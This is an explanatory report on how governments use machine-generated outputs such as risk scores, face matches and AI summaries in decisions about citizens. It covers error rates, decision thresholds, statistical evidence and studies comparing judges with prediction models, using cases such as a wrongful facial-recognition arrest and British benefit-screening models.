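# Machine-generated knowledge in decisions about citizens, and the risks of deciding in human-machine teams

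## What is machine-generated knowledge, and which decisions about citizens rest on it?

Public bodies make decisions about people largely from files of documents such as application forms, caseworkers' notes and police reports. Computer systems now supply a growing part of what those files contain. Software estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, links a benefit claimant to a tax record, condenses an asylum interview to a page, or marks a payslip as a probable forgery. Each of these outputs is machine-generated knowledge, which means a claim about a person or case that a computer system has produced or assessed and that a decision-maker treats as information, whether or not it is true.

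Here, "citizen" means anyone whom a public decision affects, including residents, applicants and defendants without citizenship. A decision team is one or more officials together with the system whose output they use to reach a decision. Such teams now take part in decisions to jail people, take children from their parents and refuse asylum. It is an open question whether they do less harm than officials who work without the machine.

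### Four forms of claim

The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* lists four kinds of output in its definition of an AI system: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Recommendations and decisions concern what happens to a claim once the system has made it. It is more useful to divide the claims themselves by how an official could check them.

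A prediction is usually a risk score, a number that ranks people by their estimated chance of a specified outcome, such as a new arrest within two years. The score is based on what happened to other people with similar records. Nobody can check it on the day of the decision, because the outcome is still in the future.

A match is a claim that two records or two face images belong to the same person. The claim is already true or false when the system makes it, and an official can check it with a fingerprint, an address or a phone call.

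A generated account is a summary, a transcript or a draft. Increasingly, these accounts come from large language models, which are systems trained on text to generate text. An account can be wrong because something was made up or left out, and the only full check is to read or hear the original, which takes the time the account was meant to save.

An assessment is a judgement that evidence is credible or that a claim is valid. It depends on a standard as well as on facts, so two careful officials can read the same transcript of a frightened person's testimony and disagree about how many inconsistencies should count against her.

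Even a simple if-then rule can produce a match or an assessment, although the OECD notes that some people would not call such a rule AI. One form of machine-generated knowledge can also be an input to another. For example, a wrong match puts a stranger's debts into a person's risk score, and a summary that leaves out an injury affects the assessment of the whole claim.

A facial-recognition match may establish little, as a case from North Dakota shows. In the spring of 2025 someone used false identity documents to take money from banks around Fargo. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran the photograph on a fake ID through Clearview AI, a commercial face-search system with billions of images scraped from the internet. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* (CNN) reports that the system returned a potential suspect who resembled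 Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the West Fargo police had also submitted the surveillance photographs, as Fargo's police chief admitted at a press conference (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). The photograph on a fake ID may not show the person who carries it. The match may well have been correct in that the two photographs looked alike, but it could not have established that Lipps was the woman at the bank, which was the claim the detectives acted on.

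### How much is left to the official

Systems also differ in how much they leave for a human to do. Five degrees cover most arrangements.

| Degree | What the system does | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Adds a claim to the file | Weighs it with the rest and decides |
| Recommends | Proposes an outcome | Accepts the proposal or overrides it |
| Selects | Picks the people whom officials will examine | Decides the selected cases and never sees the others |
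| Decides unless someone objects | Sets an outcome that takes effect by default | May step in |
| Decides and acts | Sets the outcome and carries it out | Nothing, until someone complains |

Selection is easy to underrate because an official may freely decide every case on her desk while the system determines which cases reach her. The degrees also describe how a system is designed to be used, and practice can differ. If a caseworker has four minutes per file and accepts every recommendation, the system in effect decides unless someone objects. In the Lipps case the software only informed, and both a detective and the judge who signed the warrant were involved between the match and the arrest.

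### Where governments use it, and how much

Since 2016, child protection hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score estimating the chance that a child named in a report will later enter foster care. Since 2017, judges in New Jersey have received scores estimating the chance that a defendant released before trial will miss court or be arrested again. The US Social Security Administration listed 17 uses of AI in 2025 to support service delivery and benefits processing, according to the think tank Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The agency that runs Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, announced a six-state programme in 2025 in which contractors use AI to help review requests for certain treatments before Medicare pays for them. The British Home Office reported in 2025 on trials of a tool that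 summarises asylum interviews for caseworkers. The FBI's 2025 inventory of AI uses includes nine high-impact ones, including facial recognition, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

The best official count comes from the United States, where the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects an inventory of AI uses from federal agencies every year. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 entries, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Estimates of growth depend on the 2024 total used. Global Government Forum counts 1,757 uses in 2024 and so finds growth of 105%, while Brookings finds 69%, which fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in *Government Use of AI*, by the campaign group EPIC. Some of the growth reflects changes in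 reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, from the trade outlet FedScoop, reports that the agency's spokeswoman attributed the jump to such changes.

Most entries have little to do with decisions about individuals. The 445 "high-impact" uses, 12.3% of the total, matter more for citizens. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the US government's personnel office (OPM), sets out the two-part test for this label. The system's output must serve as a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as a person's health, housing or access to government services.

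The first half of the test is in dispute. The 2024 rule covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies downgraded after the wording changed, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of these downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis. They placed another 110 uses in a new class, presumed high-impact but found not to be. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that officials can hardly tell whether an output is the principal basis when a human also takes part, and that it is much easier to tell whether the output is part of the process at all. She seems right. On the narrow reading, an agency could argue that the face match in Fargo fell outside the test, because detectives say they also took other investigative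 steps.

The inventory also has large gaps. It leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products in bulk, without listing each one, unless the use is high-impact. This gap matters more as chatbots spread. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that uses of text- and image-generating systems at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The federal inventory also does not cover states, counties and cities, which run child protection, most criminal courts and most police forces. In the District of Columbia alone, EPIC found 20 agencies that use automated systems for decisions such as who receives benefits or public housing.

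Other countries publish less. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a list of over 400 systems at 42 institutions, from early experiments to tools in daily use, the oldest dating from 1994. Britain's register covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. It held 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI site, puts the number at 125. None of these registers counts decisions or people, so one entry may stand for a pilot in a single office or for a system that screens every claimant in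 the country.

### Irreversible harm

Irreversible harm is harm that a later correction, appeal or payment cannot undo. It comes in degrees, up to death, which has no remedy. If an agency delays a benefit payment by two weeks, paying the arrears undoes nearly all the harm to a household with savings. A false debt, like those in Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is worse. The agency can cancel the debt and refund the money, but the refund does not restore a home the family has lost in the meantime. Compensation for wrongful detention does not return the months spent in custody. A court can send a removed child back to her parents, but she may by then have spent a formative year with strangers and may no longer turn to her parents for comfort.

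The law may thus allow a decision to be reversed even when nobody can reverse the harm. Lipps's case is an example. Officers arrested her on 14 July 2025. Her lawyer in North Dakota obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, and on 23 December the detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges. She left custody the next day, after more than five months. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so prosecutors may file the charges again. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* describes a lawsuit in which Lipps says she lost her home, her car and other possessions while in jail.

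No court has ruled on those claims. The match may not account for the whole detention, since part of the time in Tennessee reportedly also concerned unrelated probation violations. Fargo denies that it broke the law. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city admits that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition.

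Inaction can do irreversible harm too. When a hotline worker screens out a report about a child in real danger, the decision looks mild but may end in the child's death. A safeguard that only makes officials slower to act will prevent some of the harm from action while increasing the harm from inaction.

### The vocabulary of error

A false positive is a person the system flags even though the outcome is absent or would not have occurred. A false negative is a person the system does not flag even though the outcome is present or does occur. The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs.

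Suppose that a county receives 10,000 reports about children and that serious harm will follow in 2% of them, or 200. A system flags 80% of those 200 and 10% of the other 9,800. This produces 160 correct flags, 40 false negatives and 980 false positives, so about 86% of the flagged reports are false positives. The share is this high because the base rate of serious harm is low. There are so many more harmless cases than dangerous ones that a small error rate among the harmless cases produces more flags than a high success rate among the dangerous ones.

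The county can move the threshold, the score above which it treats a case differently. With a higher threshold, the same system might flag 100 of the 200 dangerous cases and 196 of the others. False positives would fall by four fifths, and false negatives would rise from 40 to 100. Which threshold is better depends on how the county weighs an unnecessary investigation against failing to protect a child, so the choice can't be made on statistics alone.

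Two further terms, calibration and AUC, describe the scores themselves. Scores are calibrated when predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in five families with a score of 20% should go on to show the outcome. The AUC measures ranking. It is the chance that a system scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gave every family in the example a score of 2%, it would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5, making it useless for deciding whom to visit. Dividing all of a good system's scores by ten would ruin its calibration without changing its AUC.

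Using the word "accuracy" loosely hides these differences. EPIC describes a fraud-detection system that wrongly flagged 600,000 eligible benefit claimants and was "only 46% accurate". The first figure is an alarming number of false positives. The second could be the share of flags that were correct or the share of all claims that the system classified correctly, and a low figure would mean something very different in each case.

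### Why governments adopt these systems, and what to compare them with

Governments give capacity and consistency as their main reasons for using machine-generated knowledge. In a press release on its register, the UK government promised quick and accurate decisions and smaller backlogs, and the OECD attributes governments' interest partly to continuing pressure on budgets. On consistency, officials differ from one another, and the same official may judge the same case differently on another day, whereas a fixed scoring formula always gives the same number for the same data. But a formula with a mistake in it repeats that mistake in every similar case, while different officials would make different mistakes. The consistency argument also does not fully apply to large language models, which can give different answers to the same file.

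The OECD also holds that governments owe people a greater duty of care than companies do, especially in law enforcement, immigration control and welfare. Grave errors alone don't rule a system out of such decisions, because officials make grave errors too. The fair comparison is with officials as they actually decide, with their caseloads, prejudices and incomplete files. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition*, a list from the campaign group ACLU of Georgia, shows that the harm recurs. But it includes neither the number of searches nor the record of police who made none, so it can't show whether detectives with the software arrest the wrong person more often than detectives with an eyewitness and a photo line-up.

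That second record is hard to obtain. A scoring system records a number for every case, which auditors can later compare with the outcome, but officials usually don't record their hunches. Detention and removal make the record even harder to obtain, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Researchers can sometimes get around part of the problem by randomly choosing the cases in which officials see the score, as one child protection trial did.

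## How does a machine output become a judgement about one person?

A risk score reaches an official after a series of choices, most of them made by people who will never see the case. In one well-documented example, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model since May 2022 to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. An advance is an early payment for a claimant who can't wait for the regular one.

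The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, sets out the steps. DWP trains the model on past claims. The model scores each new request for an advance on the probability of fraud or error. Requests above a threshold go to a caseworker, and DWP holds the payment until the caseworker responds. The caseworker looks at the evidence and approves or refuses the advance, and the result goes back into the training data. Each step involves a judgement about whose losses matter and how much, although most of these judgements look technical.

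### Choosing what to predict, and what stands in for it

The developer first has to choose which harm to look for. A benefits agency could try to predict which claimants it overpays, which it underpays, or which eligible people never apply. Of the four further models that DWP was testing in 2025, three target losses from claimants who don't fully declare their earnings, savings or a live-in partner. DWP has reason to look for these losses, since it overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024-25. But a model built to find overpayments isn't designed to find claimants who are underpaid.

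A model can learn only from recorded outcomes, and the outcome of interest often goes unrecorded. Criminal courts want to know whether a released defendant will commit a crime. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk assessment in courts and explain that the instruments predict rearrest, a missed court date or a new conviction instead. Rearrest differs from crime because police fail to solve many crimes and arrest some innocent people. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, the same rate of offending leads to more arrests there, and the model treats the extra arrests as a sign of higher risk. Using convictions instead removes some of the wrongful arrests but misses more of the crimes.

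Allegheny County's child protection score predicts foster placement as a proxy for abuse. Placement is a serious outcome that agencies record reliably, but it is also a decision by officials and courts, who rely partly on the same kind of information used to calculate the score. A high score therefore means, roughly, that a family resembles families from whom officials have removed children. If officials used to remove poor parents' children too readily, the model will repeat the pattern. Its predictions will still look accurate, because the test of accuracy uses the same placement record, which also counts undiscovered abuse as no abuse.

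Poverty programmes also use stand-ins for the input. Where governments lack reliable income records, they estimate a household's welfare from its housing, education and assets, which is called a proxy means test. During the pandemic, Togo predicted poverty from satellite images and mobile phone records. According to Devpolicy Blog's *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (2026), this approach identified 47% of poor people in the rural programme, against 33% for a method that targeted whole areas. However, 15% of people lived in households without a phone, so a better model could not have reached them. In Bangladesh, phone records identified only 32% of the poorest households, while a proxy means test identified 52%. Phone records were cheaper, so a government that chooses them spends less on screening but misses more households.

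### From training to action

In training, a computer fits many versions of a formula to past cases and keeps the one with the smallest error. The developer has to define that error. A developer who counts false positives and false negatives equally has treated them as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. Developers also choose which facts the formula may use, and leaving a fact out isn't neutral either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that age correlates with race in US criminal data, because black defendants tend to be younger, and that ignoring gender can make women look more dangerous than they are.

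The resulting score applies to everyone with the same recorded facts. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial instrument, calculates its score from nine factors, apparently with weights rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Whoever selects the factors decides which defendants count as alike. A judge may also notice things the instrument does not record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness may mislead her.

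Someone must set a threshold before a 35% risk counts as high or low, a choice that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call normative. The designer must then decide what the official will see. The 35% could appear as a percentage, a colour or the words "high risk", but the words alone don't show how close the case was to the threshold. DWP doesn't show caseworkers the score, and it mixes the model's referrals with a control group so that they don't know why a case has reached them. This keeps the score from influencing the review, but it also stops caseworkers from using any information the score contains.

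Finally, someone decides what happens after a flag and who bears the burden until the case is resolved. DWP found that its model delayed advances by a median of one day compared with automatic approval. Claimants also have to find and send more evidence. In its analysis for 2024-25, the department found that the model referred claimants aged 45 and over, and non-UK nationals, more often than the confirmed fraud in those groups warranted. It had enough data to test only age among the nine characteristics protected by equality law. It decided to keep the model, which was about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random control group. Someone who gave more weight to the burden on honest claimants could have decided otherwise on the same figures.

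### How often is a flag right?

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claimants and overpays 2% of them, or 2,000 people. A system flags 80% of those it overpays and wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000. It flags 1,600 people correctly and 4,900 wrongly, so only about a quarter of its 6,500 flags are right.

The same system classifies 94.7% of all claimants correctly, including the 93,100 it rightly does not flag. A system that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly but find no overpayments, so accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. Comparing the groups is more informative. A flagged claimant has a 25% chance of being overpaid, about 12 times the average, compared with about 0.4% for an unflagged claimant. The flag is therefore highly informative, even though it is wrong three times out of four.

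These figures also depend on where the agency uses the system. If 20% of claimants were overpaid and the two error rates stayed the same, 80% of the flags would be right. If 0.2% were overpaid, only 3% of the flags would be right. An agency that buys a system because of its record elsewhere needs to know the base rate in both places.

### The British benefit-review trial

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was trialling a machine-learning model to help choose claims for Targeted Case Review, its programme for checking existing Universal Credit claims. The department said that its staff would make all decisions on the selected cases and that some selection criteria had to stay confidential. Researchers at York Law School's Administrative Fairness Lab objected that only 21% of reviews find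 a payment error.

That figure is close to the quarter in the example and matches its source. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives 243,600 incorrect claims in 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, which is 21%. The figure covers the whole programme before the trial, when the department selected cases by simple rules or at random, according to the National Audit Office, so it isn't a result of the new model. It also includes claims on which the department had paid too little, so it doesn't measure how many claimants had received too much.

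The 21% figure also doesn't show whether the selection worked. The selection would be about ten times better than chance if 2% of all claims were wrong, and no better than chance if 21% were. In 2024-25 the reviews found errors in 20% of cases, while a random sample for the annual fraud statistics found errors in 24%. DWP reasonably told the National Audit Office that the two figures are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more while reviewers look for larger ones. DWP also reports in its equality analysis that targeting finds around 12 percentage points more error. It could settle the question for the new model by reviewing a random sample of claims in the same way as the model's selections and publishing both hit rates.

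Parliament has so far received little information. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what share of those referrals were upheld. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gives no figures and states that DWP does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. This is compatible with the trial because a review is not a fraud investigation, although an agent who suspects fraud during a review passes the claim to the counter-fraud team.

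A review also burdens claimants whose claims turn out to be correct. They have two weeks to produce the evidence, and DWP may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. The interview usually lasts around 90 minutes, according to *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023). DWP spends roughly £310 per review, based on £358 million for 1.15 million cases. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had gone through a review and concluded that the programme raises significant questions about fair process. The sample is large enough to identify problems with reviews but too small to estimate how common they are.

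### When should a score lead to action?

If an agency is willing to put costs on its errors, the right threshold follows. Let p be the probability that the person is a true case, for example that she really is overpaid. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the agency acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is better when

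(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, the agency should act only when p is above 0.9. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If his maxim means that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the threshold is about 0.91.

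Most agencies have a third option, which is human review. Suppose a review costs 0.2 and always finds the truth, so its cost is the same at every p. Review is then better than doing nothing when p is above 0.2, and better than acting when 9 × (1 − p) is above 0.2, which holds for any p below about 0.98.

| Probability p | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of acting at once | Cost of review | Best choice |
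|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 8.55 | 0.20 | Do nothing |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.75 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.20 | Act |

With these costs, the 6,500 flags in the earlier example narrowly justify a review. Reviewing them all costs 1,300, ignoring them costs 1,600, and acting on them without a review costs 44,100. If a review cost 0.25 instead of 0.2, ignoring the flags would be better, so the choice depends heavily on whether the agency counts the claimant's 90 minutes and her worry about suspended payments or only its own wage bill.

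The assumption of a perfect reviewer matters even more. If the reviewer catches every real overpayment but wrongly confirms 5% of the mistaken flags, the average cost of reviewing a flagged claimant rises from 0.2 to about 0.54, more than twice the cost of ignoring the flag. Review would then be worthwhile only if p were above about 0.45.

The rule also works only if the scores are calibrated, since inflated scores push people over a threshold they should have stayed below. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies of criminal risk instruments report calibration, so courts often lack the information they need to apply the rule.

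C_FP is higher when the harm of a wrongly stopped payment is harder to reverse. If paying the arrears repairs most of that harm, so that C_FP is 1 instead of 9, the threshold falls to 0.5. If it repairs little, the threshold stays near 0.9.

Irreversibility also makes waiting more valuable. Take a claimant with p = 0.95, which is above the threshold of 0.9. Acting now has an expected cost of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. If a bank statement that settles the question will arrive in two weeks, and the possible overpayment in that time costs 0.1, the agency should wait. If the agency could undo a mistake at a total cost of 1, acting now would have an expected cost of only 0.05, which is less than the cost of waiting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation that keeping an option open has a value of its own when one of the choices is permanent and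 better information is coming.

In child protection, C_FN can also be very large, and waiting adds to the danger. With a C_FP of 9 and a C_FN of 90, the threshold falls to about 0.09. The agency should then look for a step that protects the child now but that it can still reverse, such as daily visits or a short stay with a relative.

### Is the output knowledge about this person?

The threshold rule treats p as a fact about the claimant. Lawyers and philosophers have long disputed whether a number derived from other people can support a judgement about her. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) discusses a driver whom a cab forces off the road at night. The Red Cab company runs six in ten of the town's cabs, and there is no other evidence. The cab was 60% likely to be red, yet most people think a court should not make Red Cab pay. They are more comfortable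 with a ruling based on an eyewitness who is right 60% of the time.

Thomson's explanation is causal. If the witness saw a red cab, the cab's colour helped cause her testimony. The company's share of the market has no such causal link to this accident, so a court that relied on it would be right only by luck. On her view, an overpayment score resembles the market share because it comes from other claimants' histories, while an undeclared wage on a bank statement is evidence about this claimant.

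The distinction is arguably less sharp for some inputs to a risk score, because they are facts about the person herself that may share a cause with the outcome. For example, a drinking problem might explain both a defendant's earlier missed court dates and the next one. This argument fails for her age, which, unlike a missed court date, isn't something she did. A court that took Thomson seriously would need to know which inputs drove the score, and it can't learn that from a single number.

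David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher give a different account, based on sensitivity, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). A belief is sensitive if one would not have held it had it been false. If the cab had been green, an eyewitness would probably have said so, but Red Cab's market share would have been the same. They think sensitivity explains why statistical evidence falls short of knowledge, but they doubt that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake, and think incentives matter instead. If courts punish people on evidence that would be the same whatever those people did, obeying the law does less to protect anyone from punishment. Similarly, if part of a claimant's fraud score depends on her age, she can't lower that part by filling in her forms honestly.

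The incentive argument is strongest for penalties and weaker for decisions that aren't meant to deter anyone. A hotline worker deciding which family to visit first is trying to find children in danger, so it matters little whether the score rewards good behaviour. The argument also gives people less protection than it seems to, because a score could rest entirely on conduct they control, such as late rent payments, and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

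Others hold that a reliable process is enough. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, and on this view they may also trust a well-tested score. But in the overpayment example, the process does not reliably show that a flagged claimant is overpaid, since three quarters of them aren't. If its scores are calibrated, it reliably shows only that about a quarter of claimants like her are overpaid.

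The usual objection is that one output belongs to many processes. The example system is right about 95% of all claimants and 25% of flagged ones, and it might be right about only 10% of flagged claimants who are self-employed. It is unclear which of these figures is its reliability for a self-employed woman whom it has flagged. A defender can answer that the agency should use the narrowest group for which it has enough data. This is sensible, but it doesn't pick out a single group, because she is also a tenant, a mother and a recent arrival, and each description may give a different rate.

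### Equally accurate models that disagree

In machine learning, several models can perform almost equally well on the same prediction problem but contradict one another about individuals. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun studied such problems in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) restates the definition formally. A problem exhibits predictive multiplicity if some model's error rate is within a small tolerance of the best model's and the two models give different predictions for at least one person.

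Because a conflicting prediction for one person is enough to count, Marx, Calmon and Ustun also proposed two measures of how many people are affected. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one of the competing models. Discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction changes when the agency swaps the best model for a single competitor. If three competitors each disagree with the best model on a different 50 of 1,000 defendants, discrepancy is 5% and ambiguity is 15%. For those 150 people, the prediction depends on which of several equally defensible models the developer kept.

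Two models can give identical yes-or-no answers and still assign the same person very different risks. In an illustration in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), one such model puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other puts it at 40.0%. Under the costs used above, an agency would review her if it used the second model but not if it used the first. Both numbers could be calibrated if each model groups her with different people, in which case neither would be a better candidate for her real probability.

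In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues trained many models on resampled versions of the same data and measured how often two of them agreed about a given person. The models agreed almost every time about some people, but split so evenly about others that the prediction was close to a coin toss.

One good reply to this objection is that officials disagree too, and which caseworker a claimant gets may matter more than which model the agency uses. That answers anyone who wants to replace scores with unaided officials, but it doesn't make the score less arbitrary. Another good reply is that an agency can measure the problem and reduce it. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical prediction, found that models disagree more about some patients than others, and that higher-capacity models, which can fit more complex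 patterns, disagree less because they are more accurate. Cooper and colleagues combined many models and had the system give no answer when the models disagreed too much, so those cases have to be decided another way.

The medical result may not carry over to courts. Criminal risk instruments usually work from a few recorded facts about a person, and a more powerful model can't supply facts missing from the record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence that complex models beat simple ones on such data.

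How much this matters depends on how the score is used. An agency choosing whom to review needs to know only that flagged people are overpaid more often than others, which testing the score can establish. To find that a particular claimant was overpaid, the agency needs evidence that would have been different if she hadn't been, such as a payslip or a bank record, and it can usually get it. No such evidence exists for pretrial detention, because the crime the judge fears has not happened. A judge who detains someone on instinct is also reasoning from how other defendants behaved, so Thomson's objection, if sound, counts against preventive detention with or without a machine.

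## Do machines predict better than officials?

A bail judge's prediction and a risk score are both based on how other defendants behaved, so it matters which is more accurate. Research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 has mostly favoured formulas over experts, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). The same paper explains why the two are hard to compare in a courtroom, where the expert's decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

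### How well the instruments rank people

Most studies of risk instruments report the area under the curve (AUC). In the reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collected, it ranges from 0.64 to 0.73 for six US pretrial instruments, including the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS, a commercial score. An instrument in that range scores a defendant who will miss court higher than one who won't in 64 to 73 of 100 such pairs.

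Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss court and that the instrument has an AUC of 0.70. If the scores of those who would miss court and those who would appear follow bell curves of equal width, the 200 highest-scoring defendants will include about 78 who would miss court. Picking 200 people at random would find 40 on average, so the score nearly doubles the hit rate. But if a judge jailed the 200 highest scorers, about 122 of them, or three in five, would have appeared in court.

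Results for sentencing instruments vary more. One review of nine instruments found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range narrowed to 0.57–0.75, so some of the spread probably comes from small samples. An older analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries put the average AUC at 0.66 for general offending, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi don't think the evidence shows which instrument is best, or how any of them would perform outside the place where researchers tested it.

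Few of these studies report calibration, probably because many instruments produce points or categories instead of probabilities. Researchers can calculate the AUC for any instrument that ranks people, but to check calibration they need a predicted rate for each score or category to compare with the observed rate.

Most of the deployed instruments also use an old-fashioned method, adding up weighted factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal justice agency that used more advanced machine learning, Pennsylvania's parole board, whose system combines the predictions of many decision trees. The best-known comparison of judges with a machine, discussed below, used a more complex model than most courts have.

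### Why judges' predictions are hard to check

Researchers can see whether a released defendant returns to court, but not whether a jailed one would have. This is the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine whose outcomes researchers can observe.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge jails 40 and releases 60, and 6 of the 60 miss court. A model trained on these cases will estimate the risk for such defendants at 10%. If the judge chose the 40 arbitrarily, they would have missed court at the same rate, and the estimate is right. But she may have noticed something about them that the file doesn't record, such as that they couldn't say where they would be staying. In that case 12 of the 40, or 30%, might have missed court, and the true risk for the whole group would be 18%. The court's records would be the same in either case, so they can't show whether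 she jailed 36 people needlessly or 28.

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. The problem also affects tests of new systems. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the decisions a new system is meant to improve.

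Judges also have aims other than prediction. At sentencing, they consider what the offender deserves and what will deter others. When deciding bail, a judge may release a 19-year-old because she thinks jail would do him lasting harm, even though he is more likely than most defendants to miss court. A researcher who treats her decision as a forecast will wrongly count it as an error.

Some researchers run simulations despite these limits. Virginia introduced a sentencing instrument in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated its use by assuming that prisoners would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, on that assumption, always following the instrument would have meant shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending.

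### The New York bail studies

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and three colleagues tried to solve both problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct after release, which reduced the problem of judges having other aims. The set of court records was also unusually large. In a later paper, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024), Rambachan and Ludwig, who was on the original team, count 758,027 pretrial release decisions between November 2008 and November 2013.

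To avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that chance largely determines which judge on a given shift gets which case. A strict judge and a lenient one therefore see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judge releases 900 of her 1,000 defendants and the strict judge releases 800 of his 1,000. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 900, whose behaviour is on record, and have the model pick the 100 riskiest for jail. That leaves 800 releases, as many as the strict judge made. If fewer of the model's 800 miss court than of the strict judge's 800, the model was better at choosing whom to release.

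This comparison can't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. The researchers had to assume outcomes for these defendants, and they reran the simulation under different assumptions about what the judges might have seen that wasn't in the data.

In the simulations, the model either cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or cut the share of defendants in jail by up to 41.9% without raising crime. A city could not get both gains in full, but it could take some of each. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, not offenses such as robbery. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

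The study also found that judges barely distinguished between risky and very risky defendants. Their release rate fell at first as predicted risk rose, then levelled off. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, did better at reducing crime than they did, probably because it kept their general policy and dropped the variation from case to case.

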